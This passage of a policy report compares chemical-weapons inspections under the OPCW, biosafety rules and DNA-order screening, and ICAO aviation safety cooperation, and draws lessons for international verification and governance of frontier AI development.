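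The convention came into force in 1997, and 193 countries now belong to its agency, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Companies report their chemicals to their governments, which pass the information on to the OPCW. The treaty sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules, by how dangerous they are and how much industry uses them. The table gives typical thresholds.

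| Type of chemical | Example | Yearly amount a company must declare | Yearly amount that allows routine visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: few uses except as weapons | Sarin | Almost any | Almost any |
| Schedule 2: some commercial use | Thiodiglycol, used in mustard gas and some inks | Over 1 tonne | Over 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3: large-scale commercial use | Phosgene, a First World War gas now used to make plastics | Over 30 tonnes | Over 200 tonnes |
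| Other organic chemicals | Acetone | Over 200 tonnes | Over 200 tonnes |

The OPCW makes about 240 routine visits to industry in a normal year, usually with two to five days' notice. Inspectors tour the plant, compare its records with the declaration and look for signs of Schedule 1 chemicals. Sometimes they take samples. Their instrument separates a sample into its ingredients and compares each with a library of known chemicals. In its "blinded" mode, it displays only the matches relevant to the treaty, so a company can keep its recipe secret while showing that it is not making sarin.

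Under the rules for managed access, hosts can also cover equipment, put away documents and switch off computer screens. They may let inspectors into only some of the rooms, which the inspectors choose at random. If hosts withhold something, they must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' question in another way. The OPCW has strict rules on what its staff may do with the information. Its deputy director-general called these rules essential because the inspections are so intrusive, according to the OPCW's *Twenty Seventh Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission* (2025).

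Any member can also demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory, declared or not, with as little as 12 hours' notice. The host has no right to refuse, and the OPCW's executive council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote against it. But the host can keep inspectors out of the buildings for more than four days after they arrive in the country, which might be long enough to hide a small operation. American law also lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds, although the treaty does not allow this.

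No country has ever demanded a challenge inspection. A country that did so might have to reveal its intelligence sources, would look foolish if inspectors found nothing, and could face a demand in return. The threat of an inspection may still deter some cheating, but it does little to deter a government that expects nobody to demand one.

### What inspections achieved and what they missed

Members declared 72,304 tonnes of chemical weapons, according to WFUNA's student guide, *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025). By July 2023 the OPCW had verified the destruction of all of it. Russia had declared about 40,000 tonnes and the United States nearly 28,000. The two rivals finished years late, but they destroyed their entire declared stocks under international inspection, which they have never done with nuclear warheads.

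Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened to bomb. It gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons but kept some and went on using them. Its forces also dropped chlorine, which is on none of the convention's three schedules because industry and waterworks use it widely. In 2017 Russia vetoed an extension of the international investigation that had blamed the Syrian government. OPCW members voted in 2018 to let the agency identify attackers, and in 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights.

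The full extent of what Syria had hidden began to emerge only after Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024. The OPCW restored Syria's vote in July 2026, according to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026). Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026) reported that in August OPCW teams verified the destruction of 42 chemical bombs that Assad had never declared.

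Russia's record also shows the limits of checking what a country declares. The OPCW confirmed in September 2017 that Russia had destroyed its declared stock. Six months later, attackers in Salisbury, England, poisoned the former spy Sergei Skripal with Novichok, a nerve agent that Russia had developed but never declared. Britain blamed Russian military intelligence. In 2020 laboratories found a similar poison in samples from the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. Western governments also accuse Russian troops of using a choking agent in Ukraine. The OPCW has found tear gas, which the convention forbids as a weapon of war, in samples from Ukrainian trenches. Russia denies all of this. OPCW scientists could identify the poisons, but no government demanded a challenge inspection of Russian laboratories.

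### Why chemical companies accepted inspectors

A loss of military interest in chemical weapons cannot explain the difference between the two treaties, since the United States had even less use for biological weapons. A Soviet general quoted by Zilinskas did say that after nuclear weapons arrived, chemical weapons were "a secondary means of armed conflict". If anything, governments wanted inspectors for chemical weapons because these could still matter in battle. Iraq had used them heavily against Iran in the 1980s.

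Ease of detection explains more. An army needs tonnes of a chemical weapon, and inspectors can look for a fairly short list of substances. Germs multiply, so a cheat can start with a vial and destroy the evidence afterwards. A vaccine laboratory may also have good reason to keep the same dangerous strain. But the Soviet programme was enormous, and even the brief visits of 1991 produced strong clues. Inspectors could probably have made a programme on that scale much harder to hide, though they might still have missed a small one.

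Support from industry also mattered. The main American association of chemical manufacturers helped to design the inspections, and companies in several countries tried them out before the convention was finished. Chemical companies wanted to distance themselves from poison gas. American firms also stood to lose exports if the Senate rejected the convention, because it restricts trade with non-members. The companies still pressed for limits to protect their trade secrets, as Vaynman and Volpe note. Drug companies had no similar trade at risk. They also had more to fear from inspectors taking samples, which partly explains why the two industries' attitudes differed.

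Finally, the chemical talks ended in 1992, when relations between the United States and Russia were unusually good. The biological protocol was ready in 2001, when the American administration was also preparing to leave the ABM Treaty. The protocol might have survived at a better time, but earlier American administrations had been lukewarm too, and swabs and biodefence would have posed the same problems in 1992. With only two treaties to compare, nobody can cleanly separate these causes. The best explanation is probably that chemical inspections could detect more violations while exposing fewer secrets, and that the end of the Cold War gave governments a chance to agree on them.

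### Is AI more like chemistry or biology?

The chemical convention shows that rivals can agree to inspections of a dual-use industry. Its inspectors visit commercial plants around the world, including in the United States, Russia and China. But chemistry escapes the arms control "dead zone" because armies use chemical weapons for only a few tasks, which is not true of AI.

Large training runs are the part of AI most like chemistry because they need a lot of equipment. A compute threshold could work like the 200-tonne threshold for chemicals, exempting small users from inspection. A few grams of Novichok can go unnoticed under the chemical threshold, but governments can tolerate that because a few grams cannot win a war. A similar gap in an AI agreement would be tolerable only while small training runs could not produce a model that gave its owner a decisive advantage or could not be controlled.

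AI models are more like microbes than chemicals. Anyone who copies a model's weights has the product itself, just as a few cells on a swab may be enough to copy a company's best strain. Research on dangerous abilities can also look the same whether it is meant for defence or attack. AI inspectors would therefore need something like the blinded chemical instrument, perhaps an agreed test that runs on the company's own computers and reveals only the result. Daley has called for AI monitoring that filters out everything except evidence of compliance. Chemical inspectors already carry an instrument that does this, but it looks for known substances, and nobody has an equally reliable list of what makes a model dangerous.

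AI companies could copy the chemical industry's trial inspections without waiting for a treaty. They could also have a commercial reason to support a treaty that restricted sales of chips or AI services to countries that did not join.

The Soviet programme is the best evidence for the claim that a treaty without verification restrains only honest governments. It supports Dodge and Hochberg's warning that an autocracy may sign an agreement it does not intend to keep. But the United States gave up little by joining the convention, since Nixon had already renounced biological weapons and the country still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. A country that stopped advanced AI work while its rival continued in secret might have no such protection.

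Inspections under the chemical convention led to the removal of most of Syria's arsenal, even though its government was lying, and gave Russia and the United States enough confidence to destroy nearly 70,000 tonnes of chemical agents between them. Under the biological convention, even an honest government had no good way to prove its compliance. The United States had stopped making germ weapons, but Soviet scientists kept hearing that it had not, and Alibek believed this until he saw the American sites for himself. A government that halted a dangerous AI project would have the same problem if it refused to let its rival check.

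## Safety rules for dangerous biological research

Biosafety means preventing accidents and misuse in legitimate research on germs and genes. The weapons ban does little for it, because a laboratory can obey that treaty and still let a virus escape. No other strong treaty covers biosafety. Scientists and the agencies that fund them have written most of the rules, and laboratories in rival countries follow much the same ones.

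### The pause of 1974 and the meeting at Asilomar

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species, producing recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put genes from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. He postponed the experiment after other scientists asked what would happen if the bacterium escaped. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone the experiments that worried them most, such as giving bacteria new kinds of resistance to antibiotics. Russo's *Reconsidering Asilomar*, written 25 years later, called the response "remarkably swift", since the technology dated only from 1973.

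The following February about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. Lawyers warned the scientists that they could be sued after an accident. The group agreed that most of the work could resume if the precautions matched the risk. Laboratories would provide physical barriers, and biologists would use weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. A few of the most dangerous experiments would still have to wait.

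Nobody inspected laboratories during the pause, but no violation is known. The pause was short and had a planned end, because the letter from Berg's group that called for it also called for the meeting. Dean Ball has asked who would decide that an AI pause had achieved its aim. In this case, the researchers who had paused decided, which made the pause easier to start but also left them judging their own work.

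### How containment levels became funders' rules

In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned these principles into detailed guidelines. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment, much like the four biosafety levels laboratories use today.

| Level | Typical germ | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harmless laboratory bacteria | Ordinary benches and good hygiene |
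| 2 | *Salmonella* | Restricted access, and ventilated cabinets for work that makes sprays |
| 3 | Tuberculosis | Air flows inward, and staff handle the germ only inside cabinets |
| 4 | Ebola, smallpox | Sealed cabinets or suits with their own air supply, in an isolated area |

The guidelines also ranked bacteria by how poorly they survived in the wild, and researchers could use a somewhat hardier strain if they worked in a more secure lab. For example, someone inserting random pieces of primate DNA into bacteria could use the weakest strain in a level 3 lab or a somewhat hardier one in a level 4 lab.

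The NIH could not license laboratories, but it could withdraw their funding, and that leverage extends to research it does not fund. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes replacing the guidelines after nearly 50 years. The new rules would bind all relevant research at any institution that takes NIH money. They would also cover natural germs that cause disease, while the existing guidelines apply only to recombinant and synthetic genetic material.

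Britain set up its own system in 1976, and many other countries adapted the American or British rules. The World Health Organization (WHO) published a laboratory manual with four levels in 1983. Governments could copy these rules without revealing anything or waiting for a rival to go first.

The race to make insulin in bacteria soon put the rules under commercial pressure. In 1977 a University of California team copied the rat insulin gene with a carrier that the NIH had not yet certified, then destroyed the results and started again. In 1978 a Harvard team took its work on human insulin to a British military site because the work required a level 4 laboratory. Genentech won the race that year. It had built the gene from chemicals, a method the guidelines treated more leniently, and the guidelines did not bind private companies anyway.

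Military secrecy was a bigger weakness. The Asilomar organisers left biological weapons off the agenda. Soviet scientists attended while their government was building a secret biological weapons programme. Yuri Ovchinnikov had promoted the use of genetic engineering in that programme.

The NIH began to relax its rules in 1978, as experiments showed no sign of the feared dangers. Scientists had shown that they could agree to limit their own research, but it is much less clear that this prevented a disaster.

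### Two laboratories with smallpox

Smallpox is the one case in which foreign experts regularly inspect both an American and a Russian laboratory. The last person to die of the disease, Janet Parker, caught it from a laboratory. She was a photographer at the University of Birmingham's medical school in England and worked above a room where scientists kept the virus. After her death in 1978, countries destroyed their stocks or handed them over. Since the 1980s the WHO has authorised only two collections, one at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta and the other now at Vector, a Siberian laboratory that once belonged to the Soviet weapons network Biopreparat.

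In 2007 the WHO's member states asked for an inspection of each smallpox virus repository every two years. Independent experts carry out the inspections, and the public can read the reports once the WHO has removed sensitive details, as WHO's *Variola virus repository safety inspections* explains.

The WHO report (2018) on a 2017 inspection of the CDC laboratory in Atlanta describes the procedure. Inspectors came during the yearly maintenance shutdown, after staff had decontaminated the laboratory, so that they could enter areas that are hard to reach when live virus is in use. Over five days, they read manuals and logbooks and spent a full day touring the facilities, and two of them entered the long-term virus store. Two people from Vector came as observers but did not attend the inspectors' private discussions or the delivery of the results. The team graded problems from 1 (improvement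 advisable) to 3 (immediate action required). The CDC then had 30 days to produce a plan.

The inspectors also checked on old complaints. A hose connector had repeatedly trapped the gloves of protective suits, and the CDC showed them a new design. A complaint about training records stayed open because trainers had not signed some of them. Inspectors cannot watch anyone handle the virus during a shutdown, but they partly made up for this by watching archived video of staff moving material.

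The WHO's *Biosafety inspection reports* lists visits to Atlanta in May 2022, May 2024 and April–May 2026, and to Vector in October 2023 and November 2025. The visits continued after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, while Russia kept American inspectors out of its missile bases. The latest visit to Atlanta came about three months after the American withdrawal from the WHO took effect. Inspectors found nothing there that needed immediate correction, according to the WHO (2026).

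However, inspections have fallen behind schedule. No team inspected Vector between February 2019 and October 2023. The pandemic probably explains much of that gap, but a gas explosion also started a fire at the site in September 2019. Russian officials said the fire had not threatened any germs there.

The inspections probably continue because they reveal little about either country's armed forces and help both governments keep the virus, which many other countries would like them to destroy. A committee oversees all research with the live virus, according to WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)*. In 2024 WHO's member states agreed that the two laboratories could keep their collections, with another review due by 2029.

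Inspecting the two declared smallpox collections cannot rule out a third, because even an honest government may not know everything it owns. The Scientist's *Smallpox Vials Found in FDA Storage* reported that workers clearing a storeroom on an NIH campus in 2014 found forgotten vials from the 1950s labelled as smallpox.

### Pauses on risky virus research

In late 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, caused alarm by altering H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets. H5N1 rarely infects people, but it had killed more than half of those with confirmed infections. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including both team leaders, agreed to pause such work for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year. When they ended it, they asked colleagues who depended on American funding to wait until the US government had settled its rules.

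A small group of competitors agreed to pause their research, and paused for longer than they had promised. But they had already done the two experiments that started the dispute, and journals published both studies in 2012.

The American government imposed the next pause in October 2014, after a summer in which the CDC had mishandled anthrax and bird flu. The White House halted new funding for work likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS more dangerous in mammals. The NIH stopped 21 projects and later let ten continue. In December 2017 the government replaced the pause with expert review of the riskiest proposals. Neither the pause nor the review applied to scientists without American funding.

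American grants for research abroad came with some rules, but enforcement was weak. The NIH funded coronavirus research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology through EcoHealth Alliance, a New York group. In 2021, about three years after the experiment in question, the NIH said EcoHealth had failed to report promptly that mice infected with an altered virus had become sicker than those infected with the original. EcoHealth disputed this.

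In May 2025 President Trump ordered a new halt to federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning work that makes a germ more harmful. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规引发科学界争议* (2026) reports that agencies suspended 40 projects, about half related to tuberculosis, and that the suspensions were still in force in September 2026. The permanent rules, the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came more than ten months late. They ban federal funding for work that could seriously harm society and is meant or likely to have one of seven results, such as making a germ spread more easily or weakening a vaccine's protection.

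Scientists must first judge their own proposals. A single independent board then reviews doubtful ones, and it may audit up to a quarter of those that scientists have declared harmless. Violators can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. Universities with federal money must also report risky projects that someone else funds, but laboratories without it are only encouraged to do so. According to the policy, stopping all such work would take a new law.

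Agencies had until 17 November 2026 to issue guidance, and institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up review committees. The 2025 suspensions remain in force until the new system is running.

Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter oversight, told reporters that the policy could prove too loose or too strict, according to Huxiu. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology argues for spending on safer facilities instead of banning research that could help treat disease. Berg's group had an easier task in 1974 because it named a few kinds of experiment. A broad definition is harder to evade but also covers useful work, and rules on "dangerous" AI research would have the same problem.

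### Screening DNA orders

Researchers built poliovirus from synthetic DNA in 2002, which raised the possibility that criminals could order a virus in pieces. Companies that sell DNA began comparing orders with the sequences of dangerous germs and checking who their customers were. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes the American system as a series of reactions by companies and government. Private groups developed software for voluntary screening in the mid-2000s.

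DNA suppliers that screen their orders bear a cost that other suppliers avoid. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* reports that major American suppliers have endorsed a screening law covering the whole domestic market. Their position resembles that of the AI employees who said no company could slow down alone.

Voluntary screening has also failed a serious test. In the test, reported in 2024, a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used simple tricks to order pieces of the 1918 flu virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 sent them. In its roadmap, the funder Sentinel Bio aims for 90% of suppliers to recognise dangerous orders in realistic tests by 2030, according to Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*.

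A 2024 American framework required federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screened orders, but the 2025 executive order required agencies to revise or replace it (ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* carries the official notice). The replacement came on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. Suppliers to these researchers will have to screen every order of at least 50 DNA letters, verify customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for eight years. New benchtop DNA printers must run only jobs that an approved screening system has authorised. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

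The policy does not cover private buyers. In *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), Kevin Esvelt, who led the test at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, warns that someone could still order short pieces of DNA from several suppliers and join them. In the same article, Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that the policy leaves out machines already in use.

Bills in both houses of Congress would extend screening to private customers. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, thinks access to the American market could persuade foreign suppliers to screen without a treaty. Britain, the European Union and New Zealand are working on their own rules.

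### Mirror life

Proteins and DNA have a handedness, like gloves, and all known life uses the same versions. A mirror bacterium would use the mirror-image versions. In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had hoped to build mirror cells, warned in the journal *Science* that such bacteria might escape the immune defences of people, animals and plants. They asked colleagues not to make the bacteria and funders not to pay for attempts.

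A July 2026 American policy bars federal funding for creating mirror organisms. Huxiu notes that no government has passed a law against the research and that some scientists think a ban is premature. The appeal is an encouraging example of researchers giving up a goal before anyone has reached it. But mirror bacteria were probably at least a decade away, and no company was making money from them.

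### Accidents that nobody counts

Serious accidents have continued under the rules. In 2004 researchers at a Beijing institute caught SARS and started a small outbreak that killed one person. In 2019 a vaccine factory in Lanzhou used expired disinfectant and released bacteria that infected more than 10,000 people. Scientists and governments still dispute whether Covid-19 began with a laboratory accident.

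No international register of such accidents exists, so nobody can say whether research has become safer. American institutions must report significant accidents in recombinant DNA research to the NIH within 30 days, and possible exposures in level 3 and 4 laboratories immediately. But the public can get these reports only through freedom of information requests, according to the NIH (2026). A rise in reports could mean more accidents or more honest reporting. Outside checks are rare. The Global BioLabs project counted 51 level 4 laboratories in operation in 2023, and the WHO's smallpox teams visit two of them.

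### Would the same things restrain AI companies?

Biologists limited their research most readily when few people could do the work and most of them knew one another. An accident could kill their own staff first, and a public backlash could lead to laws restricting the whole field. Frontier AI also has few developers, and many of their employees are afraid of the technology. Anthropic modelled its voluntary safety levels on biosafety levels.

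AI companies, however, have no funder like the NIH. Their money comes largely from investors and customers who want better models soon. The nearest substitutes are chip makers and cloud companies, since developers depend on them much as biologists depend on DNA suppliers. Governments could require chip makers and cloud companies to verify customers and report very large training runs. A developer could avoid detection by splitting a run between several providers, just as Esvelt fears a terrorist would split a DNA order, so the providers would need to compare records.

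American funders' influence over Chinese laboratories was never strong, and it is shrinking. The 2026 policy bans federal funding for life-science research in "countries of concern", which in practice include China. The ban may keep dangerous knowledge from China, but it also removes a reason for Chinese scientists to follow American rules.

The insulin race and the Soviet weapons programme are better guides to AI than the 1974 pause, because they involved the money and military advantage AI also offers. Researchers under commercial pressure mostly followed the rules but looked for ways around them, and the Soviet military ignored the spirit of Asilomar altogether. Sceptics can fairly conclude that professional restraint would not stop a government from racing. It could still spread safety practices that cost little and reveal nothing about a rival's work, as the containment levels did.

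Even those rules would be harder to apply to AI. A level 4 laboratory keeps its viruses behind sealed doors and filters, and the scientists inside can do nearly all their work there. AI companies sell models that act on the internet for their customers, so they cannot keep their most useful products sealed off.

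## Civil aviation safety

Governments that agree on little else apply the same basic safety rules to international flights, partly because news of an airliner crash usually spreads within hours and the victims often come from several countries. By contrast, a virus can escape from a laboratory without anyone outside noticing for weeks. These governments' airlines also share information about their own mistakes, even though they compete for passengers.

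### The Chicago Convention and the empty Soviet seat

In November 1944, 52 countries met in Chicago to plan postwar air travel. They could not agree on who would fly where. American airlines had prospered during the war while most European ones could barely operate, so the United States wanted open competition and Britain wanted an international body to regulate it. Roosevelt and Churchill tried to resolve the dispute by telegram, according to a history by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that grew out of the conference.

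Meanwhile, a technical committee drafted detailed safety rules in a few weeks. The delegates signed the Chicago Convention, which set up ICAO to develop these rules. They left each pair of countries to negotiate routes between themselves. Countries could therefore begin cooperating on safety before they had agreed how to divide the market.

The Soviet Union took no part in the conference. Its six delegates turned back at Winnipeg, Time reported. Moscow's official reason was that Spain, Portugal and Switzerland would be there. The conference left a seat on ICAO's council empty in case the Soviet Union decided to join, but it did not do so until November 1970.

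By then the Soviet airline, Aeroflot, wanted to fly to more foreign cities. The CIA's *Communist International Civil Air Activities in the Free World Since 1965* (1968) predicted that membership would give Aeroflot the right to cross other members' territory and simplify its dealings with them. In return, the Soviet Union would have to open much more of its airspace. It would also have to disclose details of Aeroflot and its airfields, according to the *Press*'s *May Join Air Organisation* (1967). But the convention covers only civil aircraft, and lets governments choose the routes that foreign aircraft follow and ban cameras on board. Joining therefore revealed far less than an arms inspection would have.

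The Soviet Union had already accepted some American safety checks without joining. Time's *Airlines Visitor from Russia* reported that it sent a new jet, the Ilyushin-62, to the United States to pass airworthiness and noise tests before flights between New York and Moscow could begin. Aeroflot and Pan American started the service in July 1968. Harris's *Aeroflot and Pan Am* sees the service as an early sign of détente between two companies that still competed for influence around the world.

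Soviet openness was limited to international flights, however. The CIA noted that Moscow concealed crashes on domestic flights but could not hide those on international routes. The prospect of new routes persuaded the Soviet government to meet foreign standards where foreigners could see the results.

### Standards that a country can decline

ICAO maintains more than 12,000 standards and recommended practices, on subjects from pilots' licences to runway markings. A new standard typically takes about two years to adopt. The council must approve it by a two-thirds vote, and it then takes effect unless a majority of member countries object.

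A country that cannot or will not follow a standard has to tell ICAO how its own rules differ, and ICAO tells the other countries. When ICAO changes a standard, countries have 60 days to report a difference. Because a government can report a difference instead of complying, its objection doesn't stop other countries from following the standard.

A country that declines an ICAO standard can face restrictions on its aircraft and pilots abroad. Under the convention's original text (United Nations, 1948), countries must accept each other's aircraft and pilot certificates only if these meet ICAO's minimum standards. If a country certifies an airliner whose emergency exits fall short, it must list the shortcoming on the aircraft's certificate, and the aircraft can then enter another country only with that country's permission. However, the system relies on honest reporting, and many governments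 fail to report their differences from the standards.

### What makes countries comply

ICAO cannot shut down a dangerous route or punish a careless airline, as Global Issues' *5 things you should know about ICAO, the UN aviation agency* (2021) explains. But since 1999 it has audited the aviation authorities of all its members. Auditors check whether a government has adequate laws, enough trained inspectors and a working system for licensing airlines. ICAO publishes the scores, and it posts a public warning if a government leaves a serious problem unfixed.

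The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, makes its own assessments of countries whose airlines fly to the United States or want to. It gives a country a Category 2 rating if the government's oversight falls below ICAO standards. Airlines from that country may keep their existing American flights, under closer surveillance, but may not add any (FAA 2000). The FAA downgraded Pakistan (FAA 2020), for example, weeks after the country's aviation minister said that nearly a third of its pilots had suspect licences. The United States applies the same test to China, its main rival, which has the top rating in the FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2025).

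These pressures combined in Thailand. After ICAO auditors found serious problems in 2015, Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding flights, and the FAA downgraded the country that December. The downgrade had little immediate effect because Thai Airways had ended its only service to the United States in October, according to Business Travel News' *FAA*. The lost growth in Asia probably mattered more. Thailand set up a new regulator and re-examined its airlines. ICAO withdrew its warning in 2017, but Thailand did not regain the top American rating until 2025.

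Airlines also need insurance. Many countries will not let an uninsured airliner land, and the companies that lease aircraft to airlines require it. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers gave a week's notice that they would cut their cover for war and terrorism, and governments had to provide it to keep airlines flying. Insurers can therefore stop an airline almost as effectively as a regulator, although they usually charge a risky customer more instead of refusing cover.

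All of these pressures depend on access to something the airline wants. They work well on a country that needs foreign passengers, but much less well on one that has a large domestic market and is willing to do without them.

### Learning without blame

The country where an airliner crashes normally runs the investigation. The countries that registered, designed and built the aircraft can take part, so a government cannot easily blame a foreign manufacturer without the manufacturer's experts seeing the evidence. Under Annex 13, ICAO's rules on investigations, an investigation's only purpose is to prevent further accidents. Investigators work separately from the police and the courts, and governments are supposed to protect cockpit recordings and witness statements from most other uses. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) proposes these rules as one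 model for AI, partly because they also require investigations of near misses.

The system works even between rivals, up to a point. When a China Eastern airliner crashed in March 2022, killing 132 people, American investigators travelled to China, and a laboratory in Washington helped recover data from the flight recorders. But three years later China had still not published a final report, and its regulator said that releasing the information could endanger national security.

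Near misses are much more common than crashes, but investigators rarely learn of them unless somebody reports them. In December 1974 the crew of a TWA airliner approaching an airport near Washington misunderstood an ambiguous instruction, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Investigators learned that a United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake weeks earlier. United had warned its own pilots, but nobody had warned the pilots at TWA.

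The FAA responded by setting up a confidential reporting system, but pilots did not trust the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which had no power to punish them, took over the reports. Its staff remove identifying details, look for hazards and send out warnings. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension. This protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents, and a pilot who has broken the rules in the previous five years may not qualify. NASA has received more than two million reports.

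American airlines also pool data. In 2007 the FAA and the industry began a programme that combines flight recordings and staff reports from dozens of airlines. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, holds the data and removes the airlines' names. An airline can see that its pilots approach a certain runway too fast more often than average, but not which competitors do better. Participants agree not to use the data to punish anyone or gain a commercial advantage.

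Collecting warnings is not enough if nobody acts on them. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan airport, killing 67 people. Investigators then found existing records of more than 15,000 occasions in about three years when helicopters and airliners had come close to each other there, including 85 when they had come dangerously close.

### How much safer flying has become

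In 2024, Arnold Barnett, a statistician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Jan Reig Torra published worldwide figures on the risk of dying on a commercial flight.

| Period | Passengers who boarded for each one killed |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 350,000 |
| 1978–1987 | 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 13.7 million |

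Flying was about 39 times safer at the end of this period than at the beginning, but the risk in the least safe group of countries was still about 36 times that in the safest. The figures end before the Air India crash of June 2025, which killed 260 people.

Cooperation explains only part of the fall in risk. Engines became more reliable, satellite navigation made it harder to get lost, and simulators let pilots practise emergencies. New instruments warned crews about mountains and other aircraft. The risk was already falling by about half each decade before ICAO's audits became compulsory. It fell faster after 2007, which is consistent with the audits having helped, but better warning systems were also spreading then.

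Some of the new technology also came from the learning system. After the TWA crash, for example, the FAA required large airliners to carry a device that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground. The inventors deserve credit for the device, but the investigation is a large part of why every airline had to buy one.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Countries normally accept each other's certificates, so most of the world relied on the FAA's approval of the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing had added software that could push the plane's nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. The pilots' manual did not mention this software, which used only one sensor at a time.

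In October 2018 a faulty reading repeatedly triggered the software on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and the aircraft crashed with 189 people aboard. Indonesian investigators published the main facts within a month. In December the FAA estimated that, without a fix, the fault could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. The FAA had already told pilots how to respond, and it let the fleet keep flying while Boeing changed the software. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed for much the same reason, killing 157 people.

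The FAA had let Boeing employees do much of the checking of Boeing's design, and Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the agency about the software. The investigation after the first crash quickly produced the necessary information, but the FAA, which had to act on it, had also approved the aircraft.

China grounded the 737 MAX the day after the second crash. The European Union followed a day later, and the United States the day after that. China was in a trade dispute with the United States and was developing a competing airliner, so it may have had more than one motive. Its decision was still right, and it could act without the FAA's approval. After Boeing fixed the aircraft, European regulators did their own checks before letting it fly again.

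Countries that accepted each other's tests of AI models would need the same freedom to refuse, and experts who could judge a foreign model for themselves. A rival has less reason than a friendly government to overlook a fault, although it may invent one to protect its own companies.

### Airliners shot down

On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines flight 007, which had strayed over Soviet territory on its way from Alaska to Seoul, killing all 269 people aboard. Soviet officials at first denied knowing what had happened to the plane, then called it a spy flight. They also hid the flight recorders, which Soviet divers had found, so ICAO's first investigation had to do without them. After Boris Yeltsin released the recorders almost ten years later, a second investigation confirmed that the crew had probably left the autopilot in the wrong mode.

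The disaster nevertheless led to new cooperation. In May 1984 ICAO's members, including the Soviet Union, unanimously adopted an amendment, Article 3 *bis*, that forbids states from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight. The next year the United States, Japan and the Soviet Union agreed to link their air traffic control centres in the North Pacific, so that controllers could quickly discuss an aircraft in trouble. The shootdown made talks on reopening the New York–Moscow route especially difficult, according to JPB Transconsulting's *Pan Am Series*, but Pan American's flights resumed in 1986.

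The amendment took 14 years to come into force, and it has not stopped armed forces from shooting down airliners. An American warship shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people, and Iran shot down a Ukrainian one in 2020, killing 176. Both governments said their forces had mistaken the aircraft for a threat. A legal ban does little to prevent such mistakes, but a direct line between controllers might.

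The amendment got its first real test in court-like proceedings after a missile brought down Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine in July 2014, killing 298 people. In May 2025 the ICAO council ruled that Russia had failed to meet its obligations (ICAO, 2025). It was the first time the council had decided the substance of a dispute between member states, according to Uniting Aviation's *The ICAO Council vote on the Flight MH17 case*. Kyiv Independent's *International Civil Aviation Organization rules Russia responsible for downing MH17* reported that the Dutch foreign minister wanted the council to order Russia into talks on reparations. Russia denies responsibility and has appealed to the International Court of Justice on nine grounds. Its foreign ministry says the ruling is suspended while the case continues, according to ПРАЙМ's *Россия в суде ООН намерена вскрыть предвзятость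 расследователей по MH17* (2026).

ICAO's strongest penalty would not help much in the MH17 case. According to ICAO, members must close their airspace to an airline that defies a final ruling, but the MH17 ruling concerns a government and a missile, not an airline. Members could suspend Russia's vote, but that would matter much less to Russia than losing routes does to an airline.

### Russia since 2022

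After Russia invaded Ukraine, Western governments closed their airspace to Russian airlines and banned sales of aircraft and parts to Russia. Russian airlines were flying hundreds of leased foreign aircraft, and Russia put many of them on its own register without the owners' consent. The FAA downgraded Russia's safety rating in April 2022, and ICAO posted a public warning about the registrations. Russia lost its seat on ICAO's council that autumn, for the first time since the Soviet Union joined (ICAO history), and failed to win it back in 2025.

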